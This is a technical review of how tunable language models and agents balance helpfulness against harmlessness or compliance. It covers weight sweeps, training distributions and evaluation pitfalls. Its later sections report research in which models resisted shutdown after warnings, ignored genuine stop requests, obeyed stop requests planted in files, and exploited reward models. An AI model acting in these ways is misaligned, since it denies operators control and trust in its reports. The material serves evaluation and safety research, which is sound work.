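On summaries, Rewards-in-Context had the highest hypervolume, but of its 11 settings, five gave dominated results, and 10 of the 55 pairs of settings were out of order.

Rewarded Soups had a less visible problem on the helpful–harmless task. None of its 11 results dominated another, but its score of 0.84 means that about nine pairs were out of order. When neither result in a pair dominates the other, each is better on one objective, so these nine pairs must have been out of order on both. In each of them, an operator who asked for more harmlessness got less harmlessness and more helpfulness.

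### Rank order by angle, and weights not seen in training

He et al. measure order differently. They draw a line from a fixed reference point to each result, rank the results by the angle of that line, and use Kendall's correlation to compare this ranking with the order of the weights. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, scored 1.00 on both the humour-helpfulness and harmlessness-helpfulness tradeoffs. Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, and Rewards-in-Context 0.78 and 0.91.

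Separately trained models also scored 1.00, but this is weaker evidence than the other perfect score because He and colleagues trained them for only five weights. Five results in random order have a 1.7% chance of being perfectly sorted in either direction. For 11 results, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

The angle can also rise when compliance falls. With the reference point at zero, the software agent's five results have angles of about 34°, 42°, 45°, 54° and 68°. The angles rise at every step, so the correlation is 1.00, even though compliant runs fell from 75 to 70 between the second and third settings. Finished tasks fell by more, which shifted the balance toward compliance. A perfect correlation therefore means that the balance moved as requested, but harmlessness itself may have fallen at some steps.

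Rewarded Soups' score of 0.96 means that one pair was out of order on harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with about nine in the Bone Soups experiment. Both studies used Llama 2 and the same collection of prompts. Their different scoring methods don't explain the gap, because sorting undominated results by angle gives the same order as sorting them by either objective. How well a method follows its setting may therefore vary a lot between training runs, and one sweep of one trained model is weak evidence about the method.

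He and colleagues also tested their model on four random sets of weights not used in training. The training weights were the 11 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They report no obvious loss of performance, and the model's results dominated those of Rewards-in-Context in most cases. But with two objectives, no new weight can be more than 0.05 from a trained one. A more demanding test would leave every weight between, say, 0.6 and 0.9 out of training and then sweep that interval.

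### How the training weights shape the curve

The distribution of preference weights used in training determines how much training a tunable policy gets at each setting. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed distributions, which would spread the weights of two objectives as follows.

| Distribution | Weights between 0.3 and 0.7 | Weights below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in the middle | 80% | 0.2% |
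| Uniform | 40% | 20% |
| Concentrated at the ends | 26% | 41% |

Of the three training distributions, the one concentrated on middle preference weights worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness. It worked worst for humour against helpfulness, where the tradeoff curve collapsed until training was done mostly on weights near the ends of the range. A distribution tuned on one pair of objectives could therefore be a bad choice for another.

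MAESTRO instead adjusts the distribution during training. In each round, the model answers eight prompts at weights drawn from the current distribution. The algorithm then shifts the distribution toward weights that had low weighted scores, and trains the model on 64 prompts at weights drawn from the new distribution. It bases this shift on each score's standing within the batch, so that an objective with numerically larger rewards doesn't dominate. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, with a modest lead on harmlessness and helpfulness and a much larger one on humour and helpfulness.

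The next table shows results for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests. The values are averages over five training runs, each with an 11-point sweep. The best-served return is the worst-served return plus the preference gap.

| Method | Hypervolume | Worst-served return | Best-served return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
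| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 2.19 |

MAESTRO performed far better at its worst weight than the other methods did at theirs, but three of them did better at their best weight than MAESTRO did at its own. An operator who always uses the best weight might prefer Bone Soups, while one who moves across the whole range would do better with MAESTRO.

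MAESTRO's weighted return was much lower near the middle of the weight range than at the ends. Part of this dip is unavoidable. At equal weights, a policy earns the average of its harmlessness and helpfulness scores, and neither score can exceed the best available to a policy that pursues that objective alone. Even a perfect policy's return at 0.5 therefore can't exceed the average of its returns at 0 and 1. The comparison with separately trained models, described earlier, can distinguish this unavoidable part from under-training. MAESTRO's algorithm doesn't include this comparison, so it may keep allocating training to the middle weights when little improvement is possible there.

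The strict end of a safety control deserves the most attention. If the developer of the software agent drew training weights mostly from the middle of the range, only about one example in a thousand would have a control weight above 0.9. An evaluator should ask for the training distribution and test most closely at the weights with the fewest examples.

A curve can also shrink almost to a point for reasons unrelated to the distribution. Lee and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method, MO-ODPO, which trains a model on pairs of its own answers. In each pair, the answer with the higher weighted score is marked as better. If the two answers barely differ in harmlessness or helpfulness, the weight seldom changes which one is marked, so training does little to make the model respond to the weight. The rebuilt model's results stayed bunched together even after more passes through the training data.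 The original MO-ODPO model, which was larger and more extensively fine-tuned, did produce a spread-out curve.

In other cases, there is no tradeoff to learn. When Lee and colleagues replaced the scorer for summary quality, MAESTRO gave almost the same summaries at all settings, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. Training one model for each end of the scale is a good way to tell these cases apart. If the two models behave differently but the tunable policy behaves the same at both ends, the policy has failed to learn to respond to its control.

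### A sweep of an image model at 21 settings

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, trained an image generator with an adjustable balance between photorealism and sketch style. They varied the balance from fully photorealistic to fully sketched in steps of 0.05 on 100 prompts, and evaluated the images with scores that had not been used as training rewards. They compared the generator with Rewarded Soups and with Diffusion Blend, which combines the outputs of the same two experts during image generation.

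| | ParetoSlider | Rewarded Soups | Diffusion Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation, photorealism | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Spearman's correlation, sketch | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Steps in the right direction, sketch (of 20) | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| Largest reversal, photorealism | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Largest change between neighbours, photorealism | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Range spanned, photorealism | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
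| Largest visual jump between neighbours | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The correlation for photorealism should be negative, because photorealism should fall as the weight on sketch rises. ParetoSlider's correlations have a magnitude of 1.00 only after rounding, since each objective's score moved in the expected direction at 19 of 20 steps. Swapping one pair of neighbours among 21 settings still gives a correlation of magnitude 0.999. The reported reversals are tiny, so the rounding hardly matters here.

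The last row uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. It can detect a sudden change in the picture that barely affects either score. The largest jump depends on the spacing of the settings, so it is comparable only between sweeps with the same spacing. In a separate test with only five settings, ParetoSlider's largest jump was 0.53, about three times as large as with 21.

ParetoSlider's control is also uneven, with most of the useful adjustment in a small part of the scale. Its photorealism score falls only from 0.63 to 0.58 as the weight on sketch rises from 0 to 0.4. The score then drops from 0.56 to 0.30 between weights of 0.45 and 0.6, which is more than half of its total range. It is flat from a weight of 0.9 onward.

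Golan and colleagues also scored general image quality and agreement with the prompt, and found both almost constant across the settings. An evaluator who looks only at the two target scores could miss malformed images in the middle of a sweep. The equivalent check for a chat model is to look for repetition and garbled sentences at every setting.

### Training intermediate settings or mixing models

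Rewarded Soups (2023) is an early example of averaging separately trained models, and Panacea (2024) is an early example of directly training one model on the intermediate settings.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the weakness of averaging with a toy model that has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and two rewards:

*r*₁ = −(*x* − 1)² − (*y* − 1)²

*r*₂ = −(*x* − 3)² − 4(*y* + 1)².

The first expert converges to (1, 1) and the second to (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), where the equally weighted reward is −3.5. The best point is (2, −0.6), with a reward of −2.6. Averaging misses it because the second reward falls off much more steeply in *y* than the first, so the best point lies closer to the second expert's *y* value. If the experts instead train on 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures of the rewards, their average is about (2, −0.58), with a reward also about −2.6.

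Bone Soups uses this idea, but its untrained settings are at the ends of the range instead of the middle. With experts trained at 70/30 and 30/70, full weight on one objective requires 1.75 times one expert's parameters minus 0.75 times the other's. With 60/40 experts, it requires 3 times one minus 2 times the other. This larger extrapolation may be why results differ on the 60/40 version. Xie and colleagues found it best or close to best on their question-answering tasks, but Lee and colleagues found that the curve collapsed on an assistant task. A software agent built this way would extrapolate at its strictest setting, where a failure could do the most harm.

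In the image experiment, the methods differ most in the middle of the weight range. At equal weights, ParetoSlider scored 0.50 for photorealism and 0.16 for sketch, which dominates Diffusion Blend's 0.25 and 0.16. Rewarded Soups scored 0.13 and 0.19, a different compromise but not clearly a worse one. Comparing results with the same sketch score is fairer. At a sketch score of 0.19, the highest photorealism score was 0.30 for ParetoSlider, 0.13 for Rewarded Soups and 0.07 for Diffusion Blend. Direct training therefore seems to have produced better compromises, as well as changing which compromise each weight gives, although the sketch scores vary so little that rounding affects which results match.

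Diffusion Blend had by far the smallest visual jumps, but its compromises were the worst by this comparison, so a smooth control can still produce poor results.

Training a separate model for each setting didn't guarantee good compromises either. With only a quarter of the weight on sketch, such a model already scored 0.12 for photorealism, down from 0.65 with none. Golan and colleagues trained these models on a weighted sum of the raw rewards, and they prove that this distorts the weights when one reward varies more than the other. The effective ratio between two objectives is

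(*w*₁ × *σ*₁) : (*w*₂ × *σ*₂),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of each reward among images for the same prompt. If the sketch reward varied four times as much as the photorealism reward, weights of 0.75 on photorealism and 0.25 on sketch would act like 0.43 and 0.57. ParetoSlider avoids this by standardising each reward, calculating a separate training loss for each, and applying the weights only to the losses.

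When Golan and colleagues combined the rewards first instead, the tunable model also collapsed toward one end. A version with a smoothed Tchebycheff formula did too, even though this formula can in theory reach compromises that weighted sums miss. They suspect that training became unstable because the formula concentrates on whichever objective has the largest weighted loss.

Direct training does not always do better. On an image-editing task, ParetoSlider's hypervolume was 0.169, against 0.167 for five separately trained models, with standard errors above 0.02. In the chat experiments, Panacea had a lower hypervolume than Rewarded Soups, even though Panacea trains on intermediate weights. Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea, though, and its developers had reported a clear lead over parameter averaging. In all of these comparisons, the developers of a method found that their own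 method did best overall, so the direction of the results is more believable than the size of the leads.

### What averages hide on single prompts

Every score so far is an average over prompts, but an operator sees one answer at a time. Lee and colleagues publish MAESTRO's answers, at different weights, to a question about which animals to hunt for fun. With no weight on harmlessness, the model lists deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. At equal weights, it still gives a list but advises checking local laws and getting a licence. With full weight on harmlessness, it answers only, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

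The answer changes from a helpful list to a refusal somewhere between weights of 0.5 and 1. Three settings are too few to show whether the answer becomes more cautious gradually or switches suddenly. The average curve can't show this either. If four prompts each switched suddenly from a full answer (harmlessness score 0) to a refusal (score 100), but at different weights, their average would still rise in steps of 25 points.

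| Weight on harmlessness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The average rises in four equal steps, as it would if every answer gradually became more cautious. Its rank correlation is 1, and its largest jump is 25. But every prompt's score jumps by 100, and no answer is ever moderately cautious. Averages can also hide reversals, because improvements in other answers can offset one that becomes more harmful at a higher weight.

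To test for this, an evaluator needs to keep the results for each prompt separate. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the evaluator should draw several answers per prompt at each setting, perhaps ten, and classify each as a full answer, a qualified answer or a refusal. Five full answers and five refusals have the same average score as ten qualified answers, but in the first case chance decides whether the operator gets a full answer or a refusal.

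For each prompt, the evaluator can then record the largest change between neighbouring settings and any reversal that is larger than the variation among repeated answers at the same setting. If an answer switches between 0.5 and 0.6, testing 0.55 and then halving the interval again will show whether qualified answers appear in between. The results to report are the share of prompts that switch abruptly, the share with a reversal, and the range of weights at which switches happen.

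An abrupt switch can be appropriate because some requests have no safe partial answer, and a software agent told to stop must either stop or carry on. The operator still needs to know where the switch happens. If the agent stops at a control weight of 0.8 in one kind of task but needs 0.95 in another, a smooth average across tasks won't show that 0.8 is too low for the second.

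## Measuring task success against compliance in AI agents

No published study appears to have varied an agent's compliance weight and measured at each setting whether the agent obeys requests to stop. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that vary something else, such as a training penalty, a limit on risk, the training recipe or the wording of an instruction.

Some of these experiments compare separately trained models, and others adjust a single model. If a developer trains five agents with five different penalties, each agent has its own training errors, and the operator changes the behaviour by swapping one agent for another. The five results show which compromises the training method can reach, but not whether one network can learn all five and produce the right one on request.

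### Penalties and budgets

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained identically from the same language model, except that one was penalised for actions the environment doesn't allow. The penalty weight was 1/40 of the reward for success. After 100 training steps, the penalised agent made 4.65 further violations per episode after its first, against 9.87 for the other agent. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 5.09 and 10.12. The penalised agent also succeeded considerably more often.

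There was no tradeoff here because an invalid action achieves nothing, so avoiding it saves time. But breaking an operator's rules can help an agent complete its task. A software agent may well finish sooner if it edits a file outside its folder, and a penalty on useless mistakes doesn't show how much work the agent would give up to respect that limit.

Two other studies adjust weights for agents, but not weights on compliance. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trains agents to be accurate and to use few tools, and its algorithm changes the weights during training in response to hypervolume. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) leaves the weights to the operator. A controller scores each possible next action as

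expected gain − λ₁ × step cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

and picks the action with the highest score. A developer could add a penalty for predicted violations, but as with Kwon and colleagues' method, any guarantee would cover one step and not the whole episode.

A risk budget comes closer to a run-time compliance control. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds one to existing agents. Before each step, a program samples several possible outcomes and gives each a risk score, using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the highest scores, giving the most weight to the worst outcomes. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the program rejects the step and the agent must propose another. After several failed attempts (three, for example), the program returns a safe fallback answer and ends the run. Each completed step uses up some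 of the budget, so an early risk leaves less room for later ones.

Pan and colleagues varied the budget for four language models while attackers inserted instructions into the user's prompt. A larger budget raised task success and lowered safety on all four models, as an operator would expect. Small reversals between neighbouring budgets are still possible because this check also works one step at a time.

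In another of their experiments, removing the budget check, which amounts to an unlimited budget, raised the attacks' success rate on GPT-5.2 from 48.4% to 81.3%. Task success without attacks barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.5%, and none of the other three models gained more than one percentage point. Loosening the budget used in the main tests could therefore make agents much less safe while barely improving task success. Any substantial tradeoff between task success and safety is probably at tighter budgets.

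Pan and colleagues recommend a budget of about 20, measured in units of their own risk score, so an operator can't compare it with a count of violations. They measure safety as resistance to attackers, but an agent could resist every attack and still ignore its operator.

### Five training recipes and one falling line

Benjamin Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* compares separately trained agents on tasks where safety and helpfulness seem to conflict. Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and wrote it into the patient's record, which earned 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

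Plaut trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of recorded runs to make a model more likely to behave as in the better run of each pair. Plaut used five training recipes: safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and both at once. Each recipe had two versions, which differed in how strongly they held the model to its starting point. Plaut tested the 40 resulting models on tasks outside their training data, using a different evaluator from the one that had scored the training runs.

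Agents that gained more safety over their starting models lost more helpfulness. The relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77), and no training recipe clearly departed from it, including the one that trained for both goals at once.

The order of training affected where an agent ended up on the line. Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survives later helpfulness training as

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

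On average, training on safety and then helpfulness preserved 84% of the score difference between safety-only and helpfulness-only training. For example, if safety-only training led to a score of 2.5 and helpfulness-only training to 1.5, training on safety and then helpfulness would lead to 2.34. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived. Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, but considers this unlikely.

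These results don't form a sweep, because no agent has an adjustable setting and the recipes have no natural order from lenient to strict. They still raise the question of whether the line marks the best any agent could do.

The tradeoff curve can't be the Pareto front of these tasks. With Qwen 3 32B as the evaluator, GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and 1.39. GPT-5.1's runs were in the training data, so the small models had examples of behaviour that was both safe and helpful. The small models may have been unable to reproduce that behaviour, but Plaut points out that some good strategies are simple. The table gives typical scores for four kinds of behaviour and their averages.

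| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
| Notices what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Looks up a safe approach, then acts | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Joint training may have failed because of how Plaut chose its pairs. Two runs could be paired only if their average scores differed by at least 2, so even a perfect run, with an average of 3, could be paired only with runs that averaged 1 or less. Outright refusals and successful unsafe runs typically score higher than that. Joint training would therefore have mostly taught the models to avoid runs that were both unsafe and unhelpful, and almost never to prefer a safe and helpful run to a refusal. Plaut suggests that joint training may instead have failed because it had far fewer pairs than the other recipes.

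Other results on the same benchmark also suggest that the training method is at fault. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. It prompts a model to list safety constraints for the task, then generates several candidate actions, recombines and rewrites them, and chooses the best. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 21.5% to 4.2%, while helpfulness rose from 6.69 to 7.06. With GPT-4, the rate fell from 22.2% to 7.0%, but helpfulness also fell, from 7.57 to 7.28.

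However, these models are much larger than Plaut's, and closely related models chose the actions and judged their safety. A more direct test would train Plaut's small models to imitate the runs that scored well on both measures. If they then rose above the line, model size couldn't be the explanation.

### Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown

Some agents score high on both usefulness and a measure related to shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a small grid before a scheduled shutdown. Each grid has a button that delays the shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the scheduled shutdown, or press the button and have time to reach a coin worth 4.

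The researchers want the agent to have no preference about when shutdown happens. It should choose at random between a short run and a long one, and then do as well as possible in the time it has. If *p*(*l*) is the probability of a run of length *l*, their two scores are

neutrality = −sum over *l* of *p*(*l*) × log₂ *p*(*l*)

usefulness = sum over *l* of *p*(*l*) × (coins collected at length *l* / most coins possible at length *l*).

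With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first tested the reward function on a single grid in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The function gives a smaller reward for a run length that the agent has chosen often. Suppose the agent has chosen the long run twice and the discount factor is 0.9. If it chooses the long run again in its third run, it gets 0.9 times the normal reward. If it switches to the short run, it gets 1.11 times the normal reward. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can vary its behaviour only by choosing at random.

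The table shows results on new grids for agents trained with PPO, and on new multiple-choice versions of the problem for a language model.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, neutrality reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary reward | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, neutrality reward | 1.000 | 0.966 |

Even an agent that chooses the longer of two runs 79% of the time gets a neutrality score of 0.74, so a score of 0.747 is compatible with a clear preference for staying on.

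In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the usefulness score doesn't capture a loss of performance. In the example with two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4 per run, while a perfectly neutral agent collects 2 or 4 equally often, for an average of 3. Both have a usefulness of 1 because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length. If the distant coin were worth 20, the averages would be 20 and 11. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but argue that scoring total coins would reward agents for preferring longer runs, which could lead them to resist shutdown.

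The high scores are therefore consistent with Plaut's falling line. Plaut's helpfulness score reflects the work a cautious agent leaves undone, but the usefulness score doesn't reflect the coins a neutral agent misses when it accepts a short run.

Neutrality also differs from compliance, because the agents never receive a stop request in these tests. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* comes somewhat closer to testing compliance by letting language models sacrifice some quality to make an early shutdown less likely. After neutrality training, the average probability of accepting this trade fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1 8B.

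Cullen and colleagues mention training on a weighted sum of usefulness and neutrality as an untried alternative. The weight would be a poor control because a single policy can get the highest possible score on both, which makes it optimal at every weight. A perfectly trained agent therefore wouldn't need to change its behavior when the weight changes. A developer who wants an adjustable balance would have to use total coins as the task score.

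### Instruction wording as a setting

An operator can also adjust an agent by rewording its instructions, which requires no training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on the 144 ToolEmu tasks with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent it could quit at any time, and the third told it to quit whenever it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

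On average, the prompts worked as a control with three settings. Average safety rose by 0.17 points from the first setting to the second, and by another 0.23 from the second to the third. Seven models became safer with both changes, but the other five became less safe with one of them. The table shows the safety scores of those five and of the model that responded most.

| Model | No mention of quitting | May quit | Must quit if unsure |
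|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.008 | 1.460 | 2.223 |
| GPT-5 | 1.783 | 1.752 | 2.113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.877 | 0.871 | 1.240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.450 | 0.467 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.438 | 0.403 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.602 |

The largest fall is 0.057 points. If scores vary by about one point between tasks, each average has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could explain all five reversals. The lack of response from some models is a bigger concern. Llama 3.1 8B didn't quit a single task under the strictest prompt.

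The safety gains seem to come with almost no loss of helpfulness, which fell by only 0.03 on average. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks under the strictest prompt, but its helpfulness fell by just 0.015 points. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

The scoring may be partly responsible. Plaut found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness prompt essentially has the evaluator judge whether the agent completed the task safely, and removed every reference to safety from it. Under the original prompt, an unsafe success already scores poorly, so an agent loses little helpfulness by quitting instead. Bonagiri and colleagues, who followed ToolEmu's evaluation, scored Llama 3.1 8B at 0.78 for helpfulness. Plaut scored the same model at 2.25, although differences in the simulated tools may also have contributed to the gap. To measure a tradeoff,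 an evaluator needs a task score that gives full credit for work completed by breaking a rule. Otherwise a violation lowers both the task score and the compliance score, and compliance appears to reduce task success less than it really does.

Prompt wording also affects whether models allow a shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when the prompt didn't ask them to allow shutdown.

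Stronger wording generally reduced resistance. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's resistance to 67%, and giving the instruction priority over all others lowered it to 2%.

Models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, than in the user's message. Developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority, so an operator who moved the instruction there to strengthen it would have weakened it.

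The resistance may come more from ambiguous instructions than from self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, removed it completely in their tests by clarifying the instructions, though they don't claim their wording would work in other environments. When a tunable agent reads its control weight from a line in the prompt, the wording and position of that line are part of the setting. An evaluator should run at least part of the sweep both with the line in the system prompt and with it in the user's message.

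### Why compliance needs two error rates

An agent can mishandle a stop request by continuing after a genuine one or by stopping for a fake one, such as a sentence an attacker planted in a data file. An agent that stops at every request gets a perfect score on a test that contains only genuine ones.

ShutdownMod measures both errors. In the main experiment, Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three sources. They used six wordings of the shutdown request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as ignoring the request.

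A smaller run had no signature check. It included genuine requests and 32 requests per model that the researchers planted in files and query results. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of genuine requests each model ignored.

| Model | Bug fixing | Command line | Developer sessions | Command line, no signature check | Planted requests obeyed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
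| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |

Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine requests but obeyed most of the planted ones. Fable 5 and Qwen 3.8 27B almost never obeyed a planted request but ignored many genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both measures. With the check available, Fable 5 ignored no genuine requests on the command-line tasks, so part of this tradeoff comes from the agent's tools. An evaluator should keep those tools the same throughout a sweep.

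The planted requests all used the same wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer. On the command-line tasks, agents ignored genuine requests with this wording only 3.1% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a warning about the token budget, so other planted wordings might have fooled them less often. With only 32 tests, a count of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

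For a tunable agent, combining the two errors into one score can reverse the apparent effect of the setting. Suppose the software agent gives these invented results:

| Control weight | Genuine requests obeyed (of 100) | Planted requests obeyed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 60 |

As the weight rises, the share of correct responses falls from 90% to 69% if half of the test requests are genuine, but rises from 85.5% to 95.1% if 95% are genuine. Only the mix of tests differs between the two cases. Reporting separate rates for genuine and non-genuine requests shows that the higher weight makes the agent more obedient to everyone, including attackers. File limits also need two rates, one for breaking real limits and another for refusing edits that the operator allows.

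The evaluator also has to decide what counts as ignoring a request. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant agents neither postponed nor refused, and most continued the task. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would have missed them, so the score should depend on what the agent does after the request. Even then, ShutdownMod can't detect an agent that persuades its operator not to send a request.

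Wording and timing can change the result as much as the choice of model. In the developer sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 6.1% of requests overall but 18.2% of those that simply told it to stop. Kimi K3 treated a token-budget warning that ordered it to terminate as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out. On the bug-fixing tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored 1.6% of requests near the start of a recording and 6.1% near the end. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B's rate fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, largely because it treated early requests as suspicious. An evaluator should therefore use the same wordings and positions at every control weight.

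A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave differently in real use. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks, and 0.79 for the recorded developer sessions. An operator's own recorded sessions are therefore probably a better basis for a sweep than a public benchmark.

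Those recordings can come from a single source or from the agent itself at each setting. Using the same recordings at every setting isolates the effect of the control weight on the agent's response to the request. The agent's own recordings also capture the situations each setting leads to. When the request arrives, an agent with a high weight might be waiting for permission, while one with a low weight might be halfway through changing a database and have more reason to carry on.

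## How reward-model overoptimization distorts the measured curve

If the same reward model is used to train a policy and to score its tradeoff curve, the curve can rise at every setting while true compliance falls. The risk is greatest at the settings an operator chooses for safety, because training optimizes the compliance score most strongly when the control weight is high. For the software agent, only the part of the compliance score that comes from the command log avoids this risk.

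### The gold-scorer experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because they would have to judge the policy's outputs repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised language models against the proxies. Since the gold model could rate any answer cheaply, they could track both the proxy score and the gold score throughout.

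The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

- *R* is the gold score, which stands in for true reward. It is 0 for the starting model, and a value of 1 means one standard deviation of the gold scores.
- *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. It measures how far training has moved the policy.
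- α is the gain in true reward per unit of distance before any erosion.
- β sets how quickly that gain erodes as the policy moves away. The logarithm is natural.

True reward peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and once *d* exceeds exp(α/β), the policy is worse than the starting model. The formula can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. In Gao and colleagues' runs, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β was smaller for larger proxies. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones but peaked at almost the same distance.

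They also tested best-of-N sampling, where the formula for the gold score is *d*(α − β*d*). They fitted it on batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted scores for batches of up to 60,000. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy score, so an evaluator can't work out the true curve from the measured one alone.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to outputs that differ from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping. A compliance scorer might also learn that compliant agents often ask for permission. The software agent could then ask for permission constantly at a strict setting and still edit forbidden files.

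Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, where it sometimes appears before the first pass through the data is complete.

### Applying the formula to a sweep

As an illustration, suppose the compliance scorer has α = 1 and β = 0.5, the task scorer makes no errors, and control weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 push the software agent to distances of 1, 2.7 and 5. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to *d*, so we also assume that the measured compliance score rises by 1 per unit of distance.

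| Control weight | Distance *d* | Measured compliance | True compliance | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.70 | 1.36 | 2 |
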